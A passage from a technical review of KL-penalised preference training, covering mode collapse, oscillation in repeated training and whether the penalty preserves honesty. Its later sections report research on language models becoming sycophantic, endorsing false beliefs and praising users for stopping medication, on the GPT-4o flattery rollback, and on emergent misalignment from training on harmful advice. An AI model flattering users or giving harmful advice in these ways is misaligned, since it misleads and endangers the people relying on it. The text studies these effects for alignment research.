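None of these measures is reliable on its own. Gibberish can look diverse because it contains many unusual word sequences, and longer answers distort most of the scores. Entropy at each token is easy to log during training, but it can't replace these measures. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

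KL doesn't distinguish between kinds of variety, and the penalty for losing ideas can be small. Slocum and colleagues' DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor. If the reference model chose evenly among twenty names, always choosing one of them would add only ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.3 points of reward.

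### Concentration at the optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the best policy under the standard objective is diverse in the first place. ("Mode collapse" means that a model's output shrinks to one or a few kinds of answer.) From the closed form, the log-odds between any two answers at the optimum are

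log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Suppose feedback on imagery, rhythm or structure would help a poet. The reference model comments on imagery 60% of the time, on rhythm 39% and on structure 1%. The reward model scores comments on imagery at 0.9 and comments on the other two at 1.0.

| β | Imagery | Rhythm | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
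| 1 | 58% | 41% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴¹ % | 97.5% | 2.5% |

A gap of 0.1 points means that raters prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.001, the optimum still multiplies that answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so comments on imagery vanish.

Comments on structure score as well as comments on rhythm, so their odds stay at 1 to 39 for every β. A lighter penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model, but it does not make the rarer of two equally good answers more likely relative to the other. This matters most where a program checks the answers and every correct solution earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that equal rewards also preserve the odds under forward KL, and conclude that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards affect diversity more than the direction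 of KL does.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims instead that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It proves that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can give. That is also true in the last row of the table, where a comment on imagery is so unlikely that a user would almost certainly never see one.

### Mode anchoring

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards of good answers and leaves the rest alone. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers above it, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor z, and every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

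r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) adds a term to the reward that, in the closed form, cancels the reference probability, so all the good answers end up equally likely. With a threshold of 0.9, the three kinds of feedback would each get a third of the probability. At β = 0.01 this takes only small adjustments, which bring the rewards to 0.900 for imagery, 0.904 for rhythm and 0.941 for structure.

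MARA replaces the reference model's mix of good answers with an even one, regardless of how far each answer's reward exceeds the threshold. The probability is spread evenly over texts rather than ideas, so an idea with more possible phrasings gets more of it. Above the threshold, the adjustment also cancels the penalty on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. This is a risk with a learned reward model, because the penalty no longer protects against strange answers that the reward model overrates.

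GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on creative prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, using one reward model for training and another for evaluation. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training | Wording | Meaning | Distinct answers | Score from the second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 | 1.28 |
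| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 | 1.60 |

The effect of training on diversity depends on the measure. Every trained model used more varied wording than the original but produced answers that were closer in meaning to one another. The number of functionally distinct answers barely changed except under MARA with forward KL, where it rose by less than two standard errors. The second reward model's scores suggest that MARA did not simply exploit the first, although both are learned models and could share the same flaws.

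In drug discovery, too, counting outputs and comparing them gave different results. MARA increased the number of unique high-reward molecules by about 4% to 12%, but broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment shows more collapse than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Equal rewards should preserve the original odds, yet all but one of the ordinary runs, at several penalty weights, ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which was more likely at the start. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

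The training process probably explains this. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO without a KL penalty as a competition between types of answer. The policy samples the types it already favours more often, so training reinforces them more often, even when other types earn the same reward. In the paper's equations, training on an informative reward eventually puts all the probability on the correct type that was most common at the start.

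A small penalty does little to preserve diversity. If the reference model gave 1 with a probability of 60% and 2 with 40%, a policy that never gave 2 would have a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from it. The resulting penalty would be 0.0005 points of reward at β = 0.001 and only 0.015 at β = 0.03. If both outputs earned the same reward, the exact optimum would still be 60 to 40, but the incentive to return to it would be tiny.

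*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising average reward, and says the KL penalty "merely opposes" it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability for that outcome, so that rare successes count for more. The KL term then only sets how far the policy moves from the reference towards a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

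Collapse can also spread between prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers models gave to maths questions. After reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different answers than the original model, even on questions where they had not yet found a correct answer to concentrate on. The same weights handle every question, so the narrowing learned on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones.

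### Tests of the penalty weight

Kirk and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the best-known test of whether a heavier penalty preserves more variety. They trained LLaMa-7B to summarise Reddit posts with PPO at β = 0.05, using the supervised model as the reference. For a given post, the trained model's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's in wording and meaning, but about as varied on the logic measure. The loss of variety across different posts was much smaller.

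Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model did not reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that loss of variety. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

They then repeated the summary training with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. The per-input diversity of the summaries fell as β rose, even though a heavier penalty should have kept the policy closer to the supervised model and therefore more varied. The quality of the summaries generally fell too.

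The exact optimum cannot explain this, because a large enough β would make it almost identical to the supervised model. The optimisation process is a more likely cause. A larger β magnifies the noise in the sampled KL estimate, and noisy updates can concentrate a policy on fewer outputs, but Kirk and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found the expected relationship over a narrower range of β. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than sampling at a higher temperature during training did. At the same β, adding a reward for novelty increased diversity further without lowering the reward model's score. Raising β can evidently increase diversity, but developers can't assume it will, given Kirk and colleagues' result.

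### Splitting KL into entropy and cross-entropy

KL can be written as a difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π over its own answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the same answers. The penalty is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so it is lower when the policy is more spread out and higher when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. In the standard objective, β sets the weight of both terms.

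Slocum and colleagues argue that this link causes the loss of diversity. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% another, the answers' Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln 4. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, so the answer that 20% of raters prefer almost disappears from the output.

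Their method, soft preference learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight γ and keeps β for the cross-entropy. The best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/γ) · exp(r(y)/γ).

With γ = 1 and an even reference, the example's output would match the raters' 80/20 split. The DPO loss also needs only a small change, in which γ multiplies the difference between the policy's two log-probabilities and β still multiplies the difference between the reference's.

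The KL penalty includes an entropy bonus that keeps the standard optimum from putting all its probability on one answer, so it is a little misleading to blame KL for the collapse. Developers lower β to let the policy learn from the reward, but this also shrinks the bonus. SPL keeps the bonus large, but it also flattens the reference model's distribution. If the entropy weight γ is twice β, an answer that the reference model finds 20 nats less likely than another counts as only 10 nats less likely. The resulting policy can be more varied than the starting model, but it can also bring back poor answers to which the starting model rightly gave low probability.

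The formula also shows that SPL works like a temperature on whole answers. Its optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/γ and rescaled. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens each token's distribution separately, so one odd token can lead to many more.

Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with DPO by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's preference data. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine combinations, and on six of them it also beat every sampling method they tried. High SPL temperatures still lowered quality, but did not make most answers nonsensical.

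Plain DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. But on the hardest grade-school problems, which took the model more than 64 attempts, SPL solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature.

Splitting the penalty also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. DPO made the supervised model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while SPL at moderate temperatures was better calibrated than the supervised model.

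Matching the raters' split exactly is not always desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in Anthropic's data, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error. Where the disagreement is error, amplifying the majority works like taking a vote. A developer who wants to preserve real differences of opinion would have to separate them from mistakes, which neither γ nor β can do.

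*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy subject to a required level of quality. One version also limits KL, and another drops the reference model.

### Oscillation in repeated training

Chen and colleagues model training over several rounds with three settings: the mixing share α, an on-policy share λ and an update strength. The on-policy share is the fraction of compared answers that come from the latest policy, with the rest from a fixed source π₀. The update strength is 1/β. (Their paper calls this quantity β, so the formulas below are converted.)

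They use IPO, which at its optimum maximises the probability of beating the sampled answers, minus β times KL. Let W_t(y) be the probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from round t's mixture of sources. The next policy is then, up to a constant,

log π_{t+1}(y) = α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + W_t(y)/β.

This process can settle, oscillate or collapse. Oscillation needs cyclic preferences, like those of the poet's three groups of raters. If each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a, and both the reference and the fixed source are even, the even policy is an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that policies near it spiral away if

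α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

They also prove that any set of preferences leads to a single stable policy if α + λM/(2β) < 1, where M measures how far the preferences are from indifference. For the poet's raters, a is 1/6 and M is about 0.29, which gives these limits.

| Mixing share | Oscillates if β is below, λ = 1 | Oscillates if β is below, λ = 0.5 | Certain to settle if β is above, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
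| 0 (fixed) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 1 (moving) | any value | any value | no guarantee |

The policy always oscillates here when the reference moves, as it did earlier under SPPO's exact updates. It also oscillates with a fixed reference if β is small and all the answers come from the latest policy, because each round then trains against the answer the previous round favoured. Mixing in answers from a fixed source helps in both cases where the reference is at least partly fixed.

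The convergence guarantee is less useful for real models because, without further assumptions, M can be as large as half the number of possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers and a fixed reference, β might need to be about 250, and the model would then learn almost nothing.

Oscillation could also be hard to notice. With a moving reference, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, one full oscillation near the equilibrium takes about eight rounds, so an experiment that stops after three would appear to show a steady trend.

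### Entropy collapse and the influence of a static reference

When preferences are consistent, the model can collapse onto a single answer. Chen and colleagues study strongly transitive preferences, in which answers have a clear ranking and each beats answers far below it at least as often as those just below it. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. With a moving reference and strict differences between the answers, entropy falls in every round after some point, and the top answer ends up with all the probability. With a mixed reference, some variety survives, but the top answer's probability can still come arbitrarily close to one.

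Sampling from the latest policy can speed up the loss of diversity even within a round. Comparing two good answers with the best answer separates them much more clearly than comparing them with a terrible one, which both nearly always beat. If three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −5, the top two differ by only 0.4 percentage points in how often they beat the worst, but by 23 points in how often they match or beat the best. As the policy improves, more comparisons are with the best answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this shift widens the gaps between good answers when a few of them stand well above a long tail of bad ones.

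They draw a pessimistic conclusion about anchoring. A more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent long-run concentration, they write, because the influence of any static source is "geometrically diluted" over the rounds. Their own update rule does not support that explanation. After T rounds, the policy that entered the process has a weight of α^T, which does shrink. The static reference enters again every round, and its total weight is 1 − α^T, which grows towards 1. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t gives the policy at which the process settles, if it does:

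log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + W*(y)/(β(1 − α)), up to a constant.

For every α below 1, the reference's log-probabilities keep their full weight, while the preference term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α), as the reward term did in the simplified derivation. This factor would be 20 at α-SPIN's mixing share of 0.95.

If the better of two answers wins 60% of comparisons between them, their win rates against any mixture of the two differ by 0.1, so λ makes no difference. At β = 0.1, the better answer ends up with the following probability.

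| Mixing share | Preference term in log-odds | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.91% |

The reference shifts the log-odds by the same amount in each row, 2.9 between the last two columns. At a mixing share of 0.9, the preference term far outweighs this shift. So Chen and colleagues are right that a diverse reference can't be relied on to stop concentration when β(1 − α) is small. Between answers with equal win rates, however, the preference term cancels and the policy keeps the reference's odds. In that case, a more diverse reference would produce a more diverse policy after any number of rounds.

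The example also raises doubt about their recommendation to prevent collapse by using fewer answers from the latest policy, which means a smaller λ. Their bound on collapse depends on λ/(β(1 − α)), which suggests this would work, but their proof multiplies the whole preference term by λ and the update rule does not. A smaller λ can prevent oscillation and may slow concentration, but in the two-answer case the policy becomes just as concentrated even with no answers from the latest policy.

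### Tests on preference matrices

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with human ratings of 35,331 answers on several qualities. They took four answers for each prompt, and for every pair they picked a quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a probability of winning. This produced a four-by-four preference matrix for each prompt. They kept 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and applied the update rule to each for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy.

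On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with both the mixing share and λ/β. In one example, the policy settled when both were low, but oscillated when the mixing share was raised to 0.9 with λ/β at 0.4, or when λ/β was raised to 8 with the mixing share at 0.45. The size of the oscillations varied widely between matrices, so a setting that destabilises one prompt may be harmless on another. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either the mixing share or λ/β drove the final entropy sharply towards zero.

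These tests use human ratings but no trained language model. Each policy is a list of four probabilities that follows the formula exactly. The method is also partly responsible for the cycles, because judging one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity can create a cycle that is not in any single rater's preferences. The 118 cases therefore show what cyclic preferences would do, but are weak evidence of how common such preferences are.

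Real training also stops much sooner. In the two-answer example with a mixing share of 0.9, the preference term reaches 2.7 after three rounds, compared with a limit of 10. If the reference gave both answers equal probability, the better answer would have 94% of the probability by then, so most of the shift towards it would already have happened. The closest test on language models is RSPO's three-round runs, in which policies anchored to the starting model ended with more varied wording than SPPO's. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

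## Whether the penalty preserves honesty and other behavioural traits

"Honesty" covers several traits, and a model can have one without the others.

- Truthfulness means that the model's statements are correct.
- Calibration means that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.
- Absence of flattery means that its answers don't bend towards what the user believes or wants to hear. Flattery here (researchers usually say "sycophancy") includes confirming a false belief as well as praising a bad poem.
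- Absence of deception means that it doesn't lead people to believe things that contradict its own answers in other circumstances.

A model that repeats a common myth to everyone is untruthful, but not necessarily deceptive. If it repeats the myth only to users who already believe it, it is flattering them. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) separates flattery from ignorance by counting a model's agreement with a wrong claim as flattery only if the model correctly answered a plain version of the question. OpenAI also tested deception, honesty and flattery separately in a study of training for beneficial traits.

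### Honesty in starting models

A penalty that perfectly preserved honesty would keep the trained model only as honest as the starting model, which may not be very honest. Training can improve on the starting model, as SPPO did for truthfulness and soft preference learning did for calibration.

Instruction-tuned models also flatter. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score models' answers for flattery from 1 to 100, using prompts such as one in which a user plans to replace surgery with essential oils. Before any special training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored about 23 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 20, compared with about 2 and 4.5 for hopelessness. These scores suggest that a penalty towards either model would preserve some flattery, although they are a judge's ratings and don't measure how often the models flatter.

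Flattery may begin in pretraining. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* looked for internal activity that distinguishes flattering answers from others in 23 pretrained and instruction-tuned models. In each model, between 42 and 101 internal units were enough to tell flattering answers from the rest. The patterns partly matched across model families, and matched best between a pretrained model and its own instruction-tuned version. This suggests that instruction tuning builds on something already in the pretrained model, though it doesn't show how often a pretrained model flatters.

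The paper then trained a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to flatter more or less, and measured how much the internal subspace associated with flattery overlapped with the original, where 1 means identical. The overlap was about 0.94 after DPO, so DPO can change how much a model flatters while leaving most of this subspace intact. After supervised fine-tuning the overlap was 0.77 to 0.80, and running DPO afterwards did not restore the original subspace.

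### Growing a trait over rounds of DPO

Roe and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether a trait grows when models train repeatedly on their own answers. Their DPO experiments all followed the same steps, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, cynicism about human nature, and a tendency to give harmful advice.

1. Seed the trait by running DPO on 100 pairs, with preferred answers from a dataset that displays the trait and rejected answers from the initial model.
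2. Sample answers from the latest model to between 40 and 160 everyday prompts, and label them as preferred. Label the initial model's answers to the same prompts as rejected.
3. Train on these pairs for one pass, starting from the latest model and using it as the reference.
4. Return to step 2.

The latest model's answers always won, without being judged, to imitate users who consistently prefer the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in the model's answers to 12 questions. The trait counted as having grown if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

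The team tried penalty weights of 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Superstitious optimism grew at all five when each cycle had at least 80 pairs. The mystical tone also grew strongly, cynicism grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. Because the reference model changed every cycle, even the heaviest penalty only limited how far the model moved in each cycle.

Trait scores also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model, even though early models had almost the same scores. A small difference between successive models was evidently enough to set the direction of change.

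The judge usually rated the models as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. Only three of the optimism runs lost much coherence, all with β at 0.025 or 0.05 and at least 120 pairs per cycle. In the other optimism runs, the number of plausible next tokens rose along with the trait, so a developer who monitored only diversity would have seen no warning.

When each cycle instead restarted from the initial model, which then also served as the reference, the traits mostly did not grow. They grew only in a run that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

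Flattery appeared only in the supervised experiments, where each new model learned to imitate the last one's answers without preference pairs. It grew in a few runs, but when Roe and colleagues repeated these runs with new random seeds, it grew in only 5 of the 40 repeats that kept the original seeded model and in none of the 40 that retrained it. The models that became more flattering still wrote fluently, but they praised users for stopping their medication.

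Supervised training on generated documents produced no significant trait growth either, though each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Keeping the latest weights is therefore not enough to make a trait grow. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers also seems to matter.

### What the restarts show about the penalty

Restarting changed both the initial weights and the reference, so the experiment can't isolate the penalty's effect, though the DPO formula gives some indication of which change mattered more.

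In Roe and colleagues' main set-up, preferred answers come from the latest policy π_{t−1} and rejected ones from the initial model π₀. For a pair containing answers y and y′, the odds that y is the preferred one are

[π_{t−1}(y)/π₀(y)] / [π_{t−1}(y′)/π₀(y′)].

These are exactly the odds that the Bradley–Terry model gives if the reward is log(π_{t−1}/π₀). In other words, the data reward an answer for being more typical of the latest model than of the initial one. If s_t is the log-ratio between the policy after cycle t and the initial model, exact training would give

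- s_t = s_{t−1}/β with restarts and a fixed reference
- s_t = (1 + 1/β) · s_{t−1} with continued training and a moving reference.

A fixed reference would therefore shrink the trait only if β were above 1, but the largest value in the experiment was 0.4. Suppose seeding raises a behaviour from 10% to 20% and changes nothing else. At β = 0.4, the next cycle would raise it to 46% with a fixed reference and 65% with a moving one. One cycle later, it would reach 95% with the fixed reference and almost 100% with the moving one.

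The restarted models mostly showed no such growth, so the penalty towards the initial model is probably not what stopped it. The more likely reason is that training was short: with 40 to 160 pairs and two pairs per update, each cycle had only 20 to 80 updates, at a low learning rate. A restarted model had to rebuild the whole trait in that time, while a continued model added to what it already had. The exception with restarts had more data and a learning rate that did not decay, which fits this explanation. However, raising the learning rate in the restarted runs mostly made the models incoherent.

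Roe and colleagues did not test this explanation with a run that continued from the latest weights but kept the initial model as the reference. They suspect that DPO's penalty may not prevent slow drift in high-level behaviour, but their results don't establish this for a fixed reference.

The DPO runs also used just one small model, and 12 questions cover only part of how a trait might appear. The preferred answers always came from a model with the trait, whereas real users might stop preferring such answers once the trait became extreme. The results show how easily a trait can grow when the labels favour it, but not how often real preference data favour such traits.

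### When preference training increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the closed-form optimum to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Divide the starting model's answers to a prompt into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Average exp(r/β) over each group, and call the results m_agree and m_correct. At the optimum, the odds of agreement are

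starting odds × m_agree / m_correct.

Flattery therefore increases whenever m_agree is larger. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, m_agree is larger if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. A heavier penalty then reduces the increase but does not reverse it.

When β is small, a few extreme scores can determine whether training makes the model agree more or less often. Suppose the starting model agrees 10% of the time and every correction has a reward of 0.5. If 99% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5, their average is only 0.05.

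| β | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 90% |

This reward model would appear to discourage flattery in a test at β = 10, but training with it at β = 0.5 would produce a model that flatters most of the time.

Shapira and colleagues point out that training changes little when the starting model is already confident in its own answer, because the probability of agreement is close to zero. This protection also depends on β. In the earlier poem example, the probability of a flattering answer rose from 1% to 99.6% at β = 0.1.

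#### From raters' preferences to the reward

If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.09, so corrections have a slightly higher average reward.

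Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias might be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because a user with a false belief will tend to think answers that agree with it are correct. They don't test this conjecture.

One study tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. The researchers took factual questions from an existing flattery benchmark and added a mistaken suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Because the researchers told the model which side to take, these answers may differ from the ones it would normally give.

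When a reward model was used to pick the best of n answers, flattery rose with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The rise occurred even though best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting model. A model trained with PPO also flattered more than its supervised starting model, but that comparison doesn't vary β, so it doesn't show how much a heavier penalty would have helped.

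#### A correction for one trait

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that targets flattery alone. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, they find the one closest in KL to the ordinary optimum. Training reaches it by subtracting

λ = max(0, β log(m_agree/m_correct))

from the reward of each agreeing answer. If every flattering answer has a reward of 1 and every frank one 0, then λ is 1 and the advantage disappears. The rest of the policy can still move as far as the reward takes it.

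In practice, this correction needs a program that recognises agreement. Such a program may miss a model endorsing a claim through selective framing, and the model could learn during training to exploit the program's errors. The paper proves that the correction is minimal but includes no model trained with it. The correction only stops flattery from increasing, so a model that already flatters before training would continue to do so.

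### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

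The account doesn't mention a KL penalty or say which model served as a reference, so we can't tell from the incident whether a penalty failed. We can use the closed form to work out what a heavier penalty could have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points lower than a frank one and the user-feedback reward scores it 0.3 points higher. The starting model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time.

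| Weights on main reward / user feedback | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| 50% / 50% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The heavier penalty limits the damage from the badly balanced reward, but it also loses most of the improvement from the good one. If the main reward was keeping flattery below the starting model's level, as in this example, a strong penalty would have pushed flattery back up towards that level.

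Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with user ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery and launched it anyway. OpenAI has since added such tests to its launch process.

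Reinforcement learning can also improve these traits when the reward targets them. OpenAI later trained a model on scenarios where it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on new scenarios of the same kind, and OpenAI also reports better alignment on tests it had not used in training.

### KL as a defence against broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated prompts. Most tests of a KL penalty as a defence against it use supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, but they directly measure whether a penalty towards the original model preserves good behaviour.

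Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains. To the usual loss they added 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the harmful training texts. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain.

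| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in every domain. It also reduced what the model learned from the training data by 31% to 62%. That reduction is welcome here because the data taught the model to give harmful advice, but the penalty would also weaken a new behaviour that a developer wanted the model to learn.

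The team measured this cost on harmless tasks.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algebra | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with redefined operators, three levels | 0% to 1% | 30% to 38% | 0% to 1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty completely prevented the model from learning new meanings for familiar symbols such as the plus sign. It did no harm on the Faroese task, which was also new to the model, and lowered performance by 3 points in reinforcement learning on mathematics with a smaller model. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether the task contradicts the model's existing habits, and realistic tasks may contradict few of them.

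The failure on redefined operators is surprising given such a small penalty weight. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 10,000, raising it to 90% lowers the ordinary loss on that token by 9.1 nats. The penalty would be at most about 0.8 in either direction of KL, so the model should learn the task at the optimum. Either training did not get near that optimum, or the code scaled the two terms differently from the formula, so the result may be weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

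According to Soligo and others, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, broad misalignment occurs because it takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in a single domain and is a more stable solution. A penalty could counter this by increasing the loss for the broad change, but the easier solution would still be available if later training dropped the penalty.

Some of the measured effect may have simpler causes. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), emergent misalignment is sensitive to small details of the training data. Differences in answer length explained most of the recovery that a few good examples at first seemed to produce in misaligned models. With lengths matched, the models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Tests of a KL defence should therefore control for answer length, since the penalty could affect it too.

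#### Penalising KL on chosen prompts

A developer can also train on one set of data and compute the penalty on another. Azarbal and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which they trained on harmful medical advice. Their aim was for the model to learn the bad advice but behave well elsewhere. The loss in *Selective Generalization* is

ordinary loss on the medical data + β · KL(trained model ‖ original model) on the chosen prompts,

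with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation as the chosen set.

Simply adding those examples to the training data did not help, and slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers gave the two best trade-offs among the methods tested. The trade-off remained at every setting, although longer training with the penalty reduced it. According to the post, another group working independently on the same medical dataset also found that KL worked better than mixing in data.

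In the comments, a reader asked why the two approaches differed so much when they used the same examples. A co-author replied that the example answers did not come from the model, so training on them teaches it the patterns of that dataset, while the penalty holds it to its own earlier behaviour. Some of the answers were also not very good, only better than the alternatives they were paired with. The co-author agreed that the team should repeat the test with answers from the original model.

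In the second experiment, on flattery, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the training data contained no flattery. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine.

In one experiment, the KL penalty was computed on conversations in which the assistant corrected a user's mistake about a capital city. The penalty looked promising, but removing the part of each update that conflicted with the chosen examples worked better. Results varied widely across the six training seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

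The choice of prompts also limited the protection, because only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented flattery on questions about that topic.

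## Training without the penalty and other ways to retain earlier behaviour

Many recipes for training reasoning models and agents no longer include a KL penalty towards an earlier model. A program usually checks the answers, so there is often no reward model for the policy to exploit. But the penalty was also supposed to preserve useful behaviour from before training, and that purpose doesn't depend on the source of the reward. Developers who drop the penalty have to hope that the policy stays close to the starting model without it during reinforcement learning, or find another way to keep or restore what the model could do.

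### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Unlike a learned reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the known solution works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar answers.

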